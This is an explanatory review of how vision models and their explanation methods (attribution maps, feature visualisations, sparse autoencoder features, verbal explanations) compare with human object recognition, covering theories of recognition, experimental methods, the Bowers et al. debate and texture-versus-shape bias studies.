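# Comparing vision models and their explanations with human visual recognition

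## Human object recognition, vision models and their explanations

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input. Given a photograph of a tabby cat on a sofa, a good one returns the label "cat", as a person would. The network may still not recognise the cat as a person does, using the same parts of the picture and making mistakes on the same kinds of image. Researchers have also built methods meant to show what a network's answer depended on, often with a coloured map laid over the photograph. This raises a separate question of whether such explanations are accurate and useful to people. A network that works nothing like a person could still have an accurate explanation. A map that highlights the cat's face may satisfy a viewer simply because the viewer would have looked there too, even if the network relied on something else.

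### How people recognise objects

Recognising objects feels effortless, but it is a hard problem because the same object can look very different. A cat seen from the front, from behind, in shade or curled up puts a different pattern of light on the eye. The viewer has to recognise all of these patterns as a cat and still distinguish them from the patterns a small dog produces. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, call this the invariance problem and treat it as the central problem of object recognition. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, describe a related trade-off, in which a system that generalises more freely across different-looking cats may get worse at telling one cat from another.

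One family of theories solves the problem by breaking objects into parts. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that the visual system first extracts edges to form something like a line drawing, then splits it where the outline turns sharply inward, as it does where a handle meets a cup. It matches each piece to one of about 36 simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, which Biederman called geons. Geons differ in a few edge properties that hold from almost any viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel. Memory then stores the geons and their relations in a format called a structural description. The relations matter as much as the parts, since a cylinder with an arc is a cup if the arc is on its side and a pail if it is on top.

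Biederman counted 57.6 ways for two geons to relate (the number is fractional because "above" and "below" apply to only about 80% of objects). With 36 geons, that gives 36 × 36 × 57.6, or roughly 74,600, possible two-geon objects, and a third geon brings the total to 154 million. A liberal estimate of the number of objects a person knows is 30,000. If those are spread fairly evenly over the possibilities, two or three geons should be enough to identify most objects.

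This theory makes specific predictions about what should disrupt recognition. Removing colour and texture should do little harm. In Biederman and Ginny Ju's experiments, people who saw an object for 50 to 100 milliseconds named colour photographs 11 milliseconds faster than simple line drawings but made 3.9% more errors, and colour gave no special help even with objects like bananas. People should also be able to recognise objects with whole parts missing, and those who saw only three or four parts of a six- or nine-part object were almost 90% accurate. Making the parts unrecognisable should prevent recognition of the object. When the experimenters deleted stretches of line at the inward corners, so that the remaining lines seemed to join up into the wrong pieces, the median error rate was 100%, and people still could not identify most of the objects after five seconds of viewing. When they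 deleted a similar amount of line from the middles of edges, where viewers can fill the gap, people did well given time. Turning an object upside down should slow recognition because it changes the relation "on top of", and so should an end-on view that hides the parts. Other rotations in depth should have almost no effect.

These results are better evidence for parts made of edges than for geons. Biederman acknowledged that none of the naming experiments tested the particular set of 36 geons, and that any theory built on edges predicts that line drawings will do as well as photographs. His theory covers only things with definite boundaries, and attributes the recognition of sand and water to texture and colour. It also has trouble distinguishing an African elephant from an Asian one, since their largest parts have the same description.

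A rival family of theories proposes that people store views of objects rather than three-dimensional parts. In *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) argue that memory holds several largely two-dimensional views of each object, and that people recognise a new view by transforming it towards a stored one or by interpolating between stored ones. On this account, recognition should become gradually slower and less accurate as the new view gets further from a familiar one. Structural-description theories predict either no change in performance or a sudden drop when a part disappears from sight.

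Tarr tested this with unfamiliar objects built from cubes that had similar parts in different arrangements. People learned to name a few of the objects from one viewpoint, then practised from several more until they were about equally fast from all of these viewpoints. Equal speed is consistent with both theories, because a person with many stored views would perform the same as a person with one viewpoint-free description. The last phase therefore added viewpoints nobody had seen. Bülthoff and colleagues report that naming times and errors rose with the angle to the nearest practised view, as the stored-view theory predicts.

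That is good evidence about those objects, but it is less clear whether it carries over to cats. Telling apart objects with the same parts is like picking out one particular cat, and viewpoint often matters little when people only have to say "cat" or "chair". Bülthoff and colleagues reply that everyone has seen cats from many sides, so stored views could hide the effect. As evidence for the other side, Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, cite a 1995 study by Liu, Knill and Kersten in which models with three-dimensional representations fitted human performance better than models with two-dimensional ones. Part of the disagreement was over which task should count as recognition, which no experiment could settle.

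The third account starts from the brain. Visual signals pass through a chain of areas called the ventral stream, which ends in the inferior temporal cortex. Cells early in the chain respond to simple local patterns such as edges. Later cells respond to complex patterns, and their responses depend less on where the pattern falls. DiCarlo and colleagues focus on what they call core recognition, the ability to identify an object seen for less than 200 milliseconds despite changes in its position, size, angle and background. They argue that the brain does this largely in one forward sweep, with little help from signals travelling back down. They base this argument on the speed of recognition. Monkeys can respond in about 250 milliseconds and people in about 350, and electrical signs of identification appear on the human scalp within 150. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual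 recognition?* adds that people can move their eyes selectively as early as 100 to 120 milliseconds after an image appears.

The effect of the sweep can be described geometrically. If each neuron in a population has its own axis, an image is a point whose coordinates are the strengths of the neurons' responses. All the views of a cat form one curved surface, and all the views of a dog form another. At the eye, the two surfaces are crumpled together like sheets of paper in a ball. Each stage flattens and separates them a little, until a weighted sum of the responses and a threshold are enough to tell cats from dogs. The stages only reformat information already present at the eye so that this simple readout can use it.

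On this account, quick recognition should tolerate changes in an object's position and size, but get worse when a single sweep is not enough. *Beyond core object recognition* suggests that this is likely when objects are partly hidden behind others, have pieces deleted, or are crowded by their neighbours. Recognising such objects may require feedback between areas.

Gestalt psychology, which Max Wertheimer launched in 1912, claimed that people perceive wholes as wholes, and that the whole can even determine what its parts are. The Vision Sciences Society's *Part-whole relationships in visual cortex* (2012), the programme of a symposium, notes that this is hard to reconcile with a hierarchy that begins with small pieces. One measurable form of the claim is configural superiority, in which people tell whole figures apart faster and more accurately than their parts. A textbook case uses four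 slanted lines, one leaning the other way. Adding the same right-angled corner to each turns the odd line into a triangle and the others into arrows. People then find the odd one faster, although the corner alone doesn't distinguish it from the others. *Gestalts at threshold could reveal Gestalts as predictions* points out that most combinations of the same elements make the task harder, and that the field still lacks a general theory of why. The Gestalt tradition therefore provides a phenomenon that other theories must explain, but much less of a mechanism. Its lasting contribution here is the idea of configural shape, which is the arrangement of an object's parts as a whole, as distinct from the parts themselves.

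Cutting the cat photograph into squares and shuffling them destroys the relations in a structural description and many of its parts. The result matches no stored view, and the whole that Gestalt psychologists emphasize is lost, but the whiskers, the fur and an ear remain. Tarr and Vuong discuss a scheme that keeps features and discards their positions, so that a face is just a jumble of eyes, nose and mouth. They think it has more merit than people usually grant, provided the stock of features is rich enough. Such a system would still classify the shuffled picture as a cat. A feature hierarchy's response would depend on how much of the layout survives to its last stage, which the theory alone does not specify.

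### How vision models turn an image into an answer

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes small filters over this grid, each a patch of weights, often three by three. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds the results, producing a new grid that marks where the filter's pattern occurs. Each further layer does the same to the grids from the layer before, so later filters respond to combinations of earlier patterns over larger areas. The final layer gives a score for each category the network knows, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. The weights are not set by hand but learned through training, which adjusts them a little at a time to reduce errors on labelled photographs. This approach convinced the field in 2012, when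 a network called AlexNet succeeded on ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. Yuille and Kersten trace the design back to studies of the mammalian ventral stream. These networks therefore resemble the feature-hierarchy theory partly because their design drew on that research, so the resemblance is weak evidence for either.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, which makes 196 patches for an image 224 pixels wide and high. It converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The layers that follow use an operation called attention, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the other patches' vectors. The weights depend on the content of the patches. Even in the first layer, a patch showing an ear can therefore use information from a patch showing a tail at the far side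 of the image, whereas a convolutional filter covers only its own neighbourhood. A final step converts the vectors into category scores. According to Yuille and Kersten, transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids of the two.

Image–text models learn from captions. CLIP, the best known, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart. Such a model has no fixed list of categories. To classify the cat photograph, a researcher writes candidate captions ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's, so the answer depends on which captions the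 researcher wrote.

A vision-language model replies in words. Typically, an image network, often one trained in the manner of CLIP, converts the photograph into a series of vectors, and a connecting layer converts those into the format that a large language model uses for text. The language model then produces its reply one word or word fragment at a time, based on the image, the user's question and the reply so far. Yuille and Kersten consider these models remarkably good at answering questions about images, but also call them black boxes whose failures are hard to interpret and say they tend to describe things that are not there. Researchers have long disputed whether any of the four kinds of model should count as a model of human vision.

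### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a picture showing how much each region of the image contributed to the model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient. Write S for the network's cat score and x(i, j) for the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. The map is

M(i, j) = | ∂S / ∂x(i, j) |

which is the amount by which the cat score would change for a tiny change in that pixel. The same calculus that trains the network delivers the whole map in one backward pass. The result tends to be speckled, and it measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. If the ears have already pushed the score as high as it will go, a small change to them alters nothing and the map leaves them dark.

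Grad-CAM, a popular alternative for convolutional networks, works at a late layer, where each filter k has produced a coarse grid A_k showing where its pattern occurs. It first gives each filter a weight, the average gradient of the cat score over that filter's grid, and then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

w_k = average over all (i, j) of ∂S / ∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

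If a filter that responds to pointed ears gets a large weight, the map is bright wherever that filter was active. The grid is often only seven by seven cells, so the finished map shows a blurry patch over the cat's head.

Fel (2024) argues in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution maps show where in an image a model's answer comes from, but not what the model picked up there. For example, a map that highlights an animal's head doesn't show whether the outline of the ears or the texture of the fur mattered. The next two methods try to identify what the model picked up.

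A feature visualisation is an image synthesised to activate a chosen part of a network, such as one filter, as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to increase the filter's response, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this hundreds of times. Without constraints, it usually produces high-frequency static that activates the filter strongly but is meaningless to people, so researchers add constraints that keep the image closer to natural ones. For a filter that responds to cats' faces, the result might be a dreamlike pattern of eyes and whiskers. Both the filter and the constraints shape the image, and a viewer cannot easily separate their effects.

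Single filters often respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoder features are an attempt to get round this. A second network learns to rewrite the first network's activity h, at some layer, as a sum of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There may be many thousands of directions d, but training penalises the second network for using more than a few at a time, so nearly all the amounts f are zero for any one image. Each direction is a feature. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the images on which its f is largest. If these all show whiskers, they label the feature "whiskers". They can then check whether it was active for the cat photograph and how the cat score changes when they set its f to zero. The label can be wrong, because it is a person's interpretation of a sample of images. Fel describes concept-finding methods in general as dictionary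 learning, which searches for a set of elements that can rebuild the activity, followed by an estimate of how much each element matters to the output.

The last kind is an explanation in words. When asked why the picture shows a cat, a vision-language model may answer that the animal has pointed ears, whiskers and a striped coat. The great advantage of such an explanation is that anyone can read it. But the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it describes what produced the first answer. Whether people accept an explanation is a separate question from whether it is accurate about the model, for maps as well as sentences.

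### How the experiments work

Most comparisons between people and models use forced choice, in which the participant sees an image and must pick one answer from a fixed list, guessing if necessary. This way, people and models answer the same question. Without a shared list, a person might call the picture "kitty" or "my neighbour's tabby" and an ImageNet network might return one of several breeds, so someone would have to judge which answers match. If the list includes "cat", the researcher can add up the network's probabilities for all its cat breeds and compare the total with those for the other items.

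Biederman preferred to have people name objects freely, because people who choose from a small set of alternatives can develop tricks that work only for that set. For example, if the cat is the only furry thing on the list, they can identify it by its fur alone.

The length of the list sets the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from blind guessing. Chance is 50% with two options and 6.25% with sixteen. A score of 60% is therefore only slightly above chance with two options but far above it with sixteen, so raw accuracies from tasks with different lists cannot be compared directly.

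Many experiments also limit how long people can process an image. In Biederman's studies of incomplete objects, the picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and a mask, a pattern of random lines, immediately followed for 500. Such brief presentation restricts people to a single glance, since the eyes typically stay still for 200 to 500 milliseconds between movements. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that people and macaques remain highly accurate even below 100 milliseconds. Experimenters add the mask because the visual system keeps responding after a picture disappears, which lets people continue processing it. The mask overwrites this lingering activity and, on the usual interpretation, also disrupts the feedback between brain areas that would otherwise refine the first impression. That makes the comparison fairer to a network that processes an image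 in one forward pass. However, the extent to which a mask blocks feedback is inferred, and it probably varies with the mask and the timing.

How long an image is shown can greatly change human performance, and therefore how closely a model appears to match it. When Biederman showed people drawings with gaps that viewers could mentally fill in, they made 65% errors at 100 milliseconds. In a follow-up with similar gaps, the error rate was below 10% at 750 milliseconds. A network that failed on such drawings would therefore resemble people tested at 100 milliseconds but not those tested at 750.

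People also disagree with one another, and the same person may respond differently on another day. Split-half reliability measures how much of a result is stable. The researcher divides the participants at random into two groups, calculates how often each group recognised each image, and correlates the two sets of figures. Each group provides only half the data, so a standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation, estimates the reliability of the full set. For example, a correlation of 0.6 gives an estimated reliability of 0.75.

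This sets a noise ceiling, which is the best agreement with the human data that a model could reach, given how far people agree with one another. Even a model that captured the true difficulty of every image would not correlate perfectly with noisy measurements. Under the usual assumptions, its expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, here about 0.87. A model that correlates at 0.65 with the human data has therefore reached about three quarters of the ceiling. Researchers calculate ceilings in several ways, some by comparing each participant with the average of the rest, so percentages of the ceiling may not be comparable between studies. When people barely agree, the ceiling is low, and a mediocre model and an excellent one can both come close to it.

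## What a comparison between people and models can show

A model that reaches the noise ceiling may still arrive at its answers differently from people, and one that falls far short may do so for reasons that have little to do with how it processes images. Researchers have mistakenly concluded that a model works like people because its answers agree with theirs, or that it works very differently because they don't. They still argue about which experiments guard against these mistakes.

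### When the test causes the failure

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in language to machines. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. Performance is what the system does when someone tests it, and many things can stop it from showing what it knows. Babies, for example, drop their toys, but apparently only because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, which suggests they know that things fall. Adjusting a test for such limits can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

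Differences in visual input can make it hard to compare people with vision models. A network receives exact pixel values, while a person views a screen with eyes that see sharply only at the centre of their view. Adversarial examples are images with a tiny alteration that makes a network give the wrong label. If the alteration is too faint to get through the screen and the eye, people's resistance to it is little evidence of how their brains process images. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them. These alterations gave a cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

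Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think readers have made too much of this result. The pictures appeared for only 63 to 71 milliseconds, the choice was always between related categories such as dog and cat, and people were only about 75% correct to begin with, when guessing would give 50%. A standard network will label a photograph of bananas a crocodile after a change of at most 1% to each pixel. Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small will ever cause a person with a clear view to make such a mistake. A humanlike sensor therefore explains at most some of the difference.

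The output format can also create a difference. Networks confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "black and white bars". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of list, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. The networks' labels are therefore less arbitrary than they look, although this doesn't mean that the noise fools people.

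The clearest false difference between people and models came from the choice of images. Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. Recognition fell sharply at the last step, and the "recognition gap" is the size of that fall. If 90% of people recognise the smallest usable crop and 20% recognise a slightly reduced version, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the algorithms lack.

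Ullman and colleagues had chosen their crops by testing people. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, instead selected crops by testing a network. They used BagNet-33, a convolutional network that processes an image only as separate patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and found a gap of 0.99. This makes sense because a sharp drop appears at an observer's own threshold, and there was no reason for the network's threshold to fall on the same crop as a person's. People and the network still needed different fragments, but this difference was smaller than the one Ullman and colleagues had claimed. BagNet-33 is also an unusual network, so other networks may have smaller gaps.

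Firestone also gave an example of a difference that remains after all these allowances. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes in a simple drawing were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples. The sensor could not explain the failure, people and networks had the same two possible answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. However, Funke and colleagues later got high accuracy on every problem in that test by training ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, on 28,000 images. ResNet-50 had already learned from ImageNet and was much deeper than Kim and colleagues' networks, which were small and had at most six layers. Firestone had checked that the task was fair, but the conclusion also depended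 on which networks were trained.

Wichmann and Geirhos conclude from cases like this that one success proves a kind of network can do a task, whereas a failure shows only that a particular network failed with the training it had. The amount of practice that people and networks need is harder to compare. With only 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 did worse on same–different problems than on spatial ones, but people have a lifetime of visual experience before they try such problems, and nobody knows how they would do without that experience.

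The human side of the comparison needs as much scrutiny. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Brain-Score is a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. Firestone notes that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on it, despite having a human brain.

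### The same score by a different method

In one of their own experiments, Funke and colleagues found an apparent similarity between people and a network that turned out to be false. They tested whether a network could tell a closed outline from one with a gap. Psychologists believe that people do this by integrating the line over its whole length, so a network that relies mainly on local detail should do poorly. Each image contained one main outline of three to nine straight segments, surrounded by stray lines. People saw two images and chose the one with the closed outline, and they were right 88.39% of the time. ResNet-50, trained on such images, reached 99.95% accuracy.

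Funke and colleagues' paper proposes a five-point checklist for comparisons, and this experiment illustrates all five points. One is to resist human bias, in this case the assumption that a network with 99.95% accuracy must be following the line round as a person would. Another is to test whether the result generalises, so they tried the trained network on 15 altered versions of the images. It handled extra segments and small curved outlines, but its accuracy fell to about chance after some changes in the colour or thickness of the lines. People scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black, and the researchers expected them to handle the other changes too.

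The checklist also asks researchers to isolate the mechanism they are studying and to separate what is necessary for a task from what is sufficient. BagNet-33 is again the example. It sees only 33-pixel patches of images 256 pixels wide, so it cannot follow an outline all the way round. It still reached almost 90% accuracy, which shows that the task did not require integrating the contour. A map of the patches that most influenced its answers showed that it relied on short segments with a loose end. These nearly always belonged to an open outline, because the stray lines had only long segments.

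ResNet-50 and BagNet both did well on the original task, but they did not use the same trick. When Funke and colleagues added stray lines with short segments, BagNet failed and ResNet-50 did not. The map was therefore informative about BagNet but would have been wrong about ResNet-50. What ResNet-50 relied on remains unknown.

The experiment does least well on the remaining point, aligning the conditions for people and the network. People compared two images, whereas the network labelled images one at a time after training on that image set, so the scores of 88% for people and 99.95% for the network don't show which is better at the task. The argument still holds because it rests on how the network's own score changed. That change shows that the high score was poor evidence of contour integration, but not that the network lacks any concept of a closed shape.

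### Networks as another species

Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, think it is too early to accept networks as models of human vision. They would rather treat networks as a separate visual species and study how they differ from humans, as a biologist might compare the eyes of two animals. They argue that vision scientists often don't know which human phenomena a model has to reproduce, and so can't say what would count as failure. They include most visual illusions among these uncertain cases, since an illusion may be a quirk or a sign of something essential.

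An object is harder to recognise when others surround it, an effect called crowding, but adding even more neighbours can sometimes make it easier again, which is called uncrowding. Networks that pool information from adjacent positions should only get worse as neighbours are added, and many of them do fail to show uncrowding. Adding an explicit stage that segments the image into objects can fix this. Comparing people and networks on this effect therefore rules out some networks as models of human vision and suggests that they lack a segmentation stage.

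A difference between people and models can be informative even if nobody wants to remove it. Vision scientists used to dispute whether a system must separate an object from its surroundings before it can recognise it. Networks recognise objects without an explicit segmentation step, so that step is not necessary. This inference holds even if the network is nothing like a brain, because it only concerns what is possible, and people may still segment first. The same reasoning casts doubt on the claim that any successful recognition system must cope with crowding as people do. Networks without uncrowding recognise objects in photographs very well, so uncrowding seems to be a requirement for models of human vision but not for vision in general.

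### From prediction to mechanism

The sharpest criticism of the usual evidence is *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022), a target article published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* alongside other researchers' commentaries.

Much of the case for networks as models of human vision rests on what Bowers and colleagues call prediction-based experiments. Researchers show people, monkeys and models a large set of varied images, then score each model by how well it predicts the behaviour or the brain recordings. But features in natural images are correlated, so things shaped like cats usually have fur. If a brain area responds to the shape and a network responds to the fur, the network's activity will still predict the brain area's activity. Bowers and colleagues borrow an analogy from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly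 predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though it works by a completely different mechanism.

This has happened in experiments. Malhotra and colleagues added to each photograph a pixel whose position indicated the category, and networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignore the object, even when people could barely see the pixel. Networks that rely on patches added to the images can match monkey brain recordings about as well as ordinary networks do, but the researchers chose where to put the patches, and only some positions gave a good match. The result proves that a high score can come from the wrong features, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary photographs.

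Other complaints concern the benchmarks as they stood when the article was written. One of the two behavioural studies in Brain-Score had manipulated its images in 17 ways to find out what networks rely on, but the ranking lost that information by averaging over all of them. Two Brain-Score tests of the same early visual area correlated at only 0.42, and one network scored 0.783 on one of them and 0.245 on the other. The match to inferior temporal cortex used data from only three monkeys. Even untrained networks, which cannot identify anything, often predicted brain activity fairly well. Lonnqvist and colleagues had already noted that networks with very different architectures get similar scores. More data might make the scores more stable but would not solve the problem of correlated features.

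Bowers and colleagues instead want controlled experiments in which researchers change one property of the images and check whether people and the model respond in the same way. Ideally, each experiment would be what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that would very probably show a claim to be false if it were false. They argue that, by this standard, networks explain almost none of the findings from a century of vision research. They add that researchers can get hints about how to improve a model from its failure on a particular manipulation, but not from a single score.

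The argument is convincing about what a high score fails to prove, but it draws too sharp a contrast between prediction and experiment. A benchmark that included manipulated images and reported each condition separately would be both a test of prediction and an experiment. Manipulating a variable also doesn't guarantee that an experiment will show how a network does a task. Funke and colleagues manipulated the property they cared about, whether the outline was closed, and the network passed by other means. The important thing is that the images distinguish between the explanations under consideration, and an experiment can do this only for explanations that somebody has thought of.

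### The replies

Some commentators argued that a model of vision must be able to take photographs as input. Schrimpf and his co-authors, who include several founders of this line of research, complained that the target article disputed the leading models without offering alternatives. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues replied in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that a model must explain findings, and that recognising photographs is a bonus. They pointed to JIM, a network built on Biederman's theory of parts, which accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between parts. JIM works only on simple line drawings, so it can't get a Brain-Score. Its ability to explain this sensitivity seems a good reason not to dismiss it, though nobody knows whether its mechanism would work on photographs.

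Wichmann and colleagues (2023) gave a more conciliatory reply in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*. They conceded that networks fail in many ways, including on uncrowding and sensitivity to Gestalt principles, but observed that such limitations tend not to last. Networks used to favour texture, for example, and some now favour shape about as much as people do. Bowers and colleagues answered that they had never proposed abandoning networks, and that modifying them was the first approach they had recommended. This progress is a strong argument against claims that networks will never do something. It does not solve the problem of inference, because a future network could match people on every current test by different means.

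The most developed philosophical defence predates the target article. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, start from a point of logic. A theory T yields a prediction O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, so the inference from a failed prediction is

if T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then O; not O; therefore not T, or not A₁, or not A₂, …, or not Aₙ.

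A network may fail a test because of its training images, architecture or training goal, rather than because networks are the wrong way to model brains. Doerig and colleagues follow the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that researchers don't directly test the core of their research programme, only the belt of hypotheses around it. For example, when the planets strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they gave up Newton's laws. On this view, failures help researchers find a better network. In their commentary *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) similarly describe networks as a language for expressing hypotheses.

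This answers the charge that the failures have refuted the whole approach. But it does not defend the claims that Bowers and colleagues were attacking, which concerned particular networks, because a language cannot be the best model of anything. Doerig and colleagues also accept much of the argument about prediction. They agree that systems very unlike a brain can predict human behaviour or brain activity, so they want a model to match people at several levels at once, from single units to behaviour. Lakatos's own safeguard is that a healthy programme keeps making new predictions, some of which come true, but that can only be judged over decades and does not show whether an individual network is a good model.

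Wichmann and Geirhos explain part of the disagreement by separating three uses of a network. As a tool, like linear regression, it needs only to be useful. As a statistical model, it should turn inputs into the right outputs. As a mechanistic model, it should also capture the causal steps in between. They consider networks excellent tools but, at best, "promising—but not yet adequate" statistical models of quick recognition, partly because networks and people tend to err on different images. A researcher who wants predictions and one who wants explanations can therefore both be right about the same network. Benchmarks can still confuse these uses. Bowers and colleagues quote the makers of Brain-Score describing it as a measure of similarity to "the brain's mechanisms for core object recognition", which is a claim about mechanisms based on statistical evidence.

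The argument continued in January 2026, when Mayo took it up in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). Bowers and colleagues had adopted Mayo's account of severe testing, and Mayo agreed that data that fit a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was unlikely to expose the claim's flaws. In a comment on the post, Bowers saw some progress, including a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail. But he complained that journals and conferences still prefer findings of similarity, and that reviewers had rejected a toolkit of psychological tests for networks three times, once because it didn't show how to improve the models.

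Bowers's main example was Centaur, a language model that predicts people's behaviour in psychology experiments. Centaur is not a vision model, but the inference is the same. It predicted data withheld from its training better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and others then changed the materials and found that it could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. By his account, *Nature* declined to publish the criticism because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it was not a theory and nobody should expect it to behave like a person in extreme situations. Bowers replied that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory. He is only one party to the dispute, but if the editor was right that Centaur is not a theory, that supports the main point that a model can predict people very well without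 explaining them.

### Three senses of "the same"

Researchers who ask whether a model works like a person may mean different things. David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes, such as an object's category from a pattern of light, and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to do so. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, whether neurons or silicon.

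Two people adding 27 and 35 can match at one level and differ at another. One adds the units, carries the 1 and adds the tens. The other adds 30 and 35 and takes away 3. Both get 62, so they perform the same computation with different algorithms, and their correct answers can't show which algorithm each used. Their mistakes might, because someone who forgets to carry gets 52 and someone who forgets to take away the 3 gets 65. A calculator that adds column by column would use the first person's algorithm, at least roughly, on completely different hardware.

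Feedback in the brain illustrates the distinction. A network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network with a layer for each step. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that the two networks give exactly the same answers. Their implementations differ, since the unrolled version needs many more units. When ResNet-50 solved the same–different problems without feedback, it showed that the task doesn't require feedback connections, but left open whether people use them. Conversely, two networks with identical architectures may rely on different features, one on texture and the other on shape, depending on their training images.

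Agreement in overall accuracy is evidence about only the computational level, and only for the kinds of image tested. Patterns of error and reactions to altered images can provide evidence about the algorithm. Brain recordings provide evidence about the implementation and sometimes the algorithm, but they too have the problem of correlated features.

### Conditions for a sound comparison

These arguments and failed inferences suggest some working rules for comparisons meant to support a claim about how a model processes images.

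- Researchers should say which level the claim concerns before they run the test, and what result would count against it.
- People and models should get comparable images, response options and viewing conditions. If identical images would favour one side, as they did with the crops, the same procedure should select images for each.
- The images should pull apart the feature of interest and the features that normally accompany it, and the results should appear condition by condition as well as on average.
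- A control model that lacks the proposed mechanism should take the same test. If it passes, passing is not evidence of the mechanism.
- The test should include kinds of image that were absent from the model's training, with measured human results for those images too.
- A claim that networks cannot do something needs more than one architecture and training method behind it, and should go no further than the networks tested.

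## Experiments that separate shape, texture and overall form

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline, the fur and the placing of the ears, legs and tail all suggest a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which of these cues the observer used. Researchers therefore alter the picture to remove one cue or to make two of them suggest different answers. Such experiments have mostly found that networks are much better at recognising the form of an object's small parts than the arrangement of the whole. Both can be called "shape", so the first experiments on modern networks, which seemed to show that people rely on shape and networks on texture, gave too simple a picture.

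### The cat with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reported the experiment that defined the debate. The researchers started with 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The elephant textures were patches of skin, while the textures for bottles and many other manufactured objects were pictures filled with copies of the object. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.

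They then merged the two sets by style transfer, a technique that uses a trained network to repaint one picture in the manner of another. If A_k(i, j) is the response of filter k at position (i, j), the technique summarises a texture by

G_kl = Σ A_k(i, j) · A_l(i, j), summed over all positions

which measures how far filters k and l respond in the same places. The sum discards the places themselves, so it captures the look of elephant skin but not where any particular wrinkle was. The technique adjusts the pixels of a new image until these sums match the elephant skin, while the responses at a deeper layer still match the cat position by position. The result is a cue-conflict image, with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them.

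Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. A response could match the shape, the texture or neither, and the main measure ignored the ones that matched neither:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top answer for an image of a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

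Later studies often quote shape bias on its own, which can mislead because the ratio leaves out images that the network assigns to neither the shape's category nor the texture's. If a network gives the shape's category for 60 images out of 1,000, the texture's for 20 and something else for the other 920, its shape bias is 75%, though it recognised the shape in only 6% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their automatically generated images seemed hard for both people and networks.

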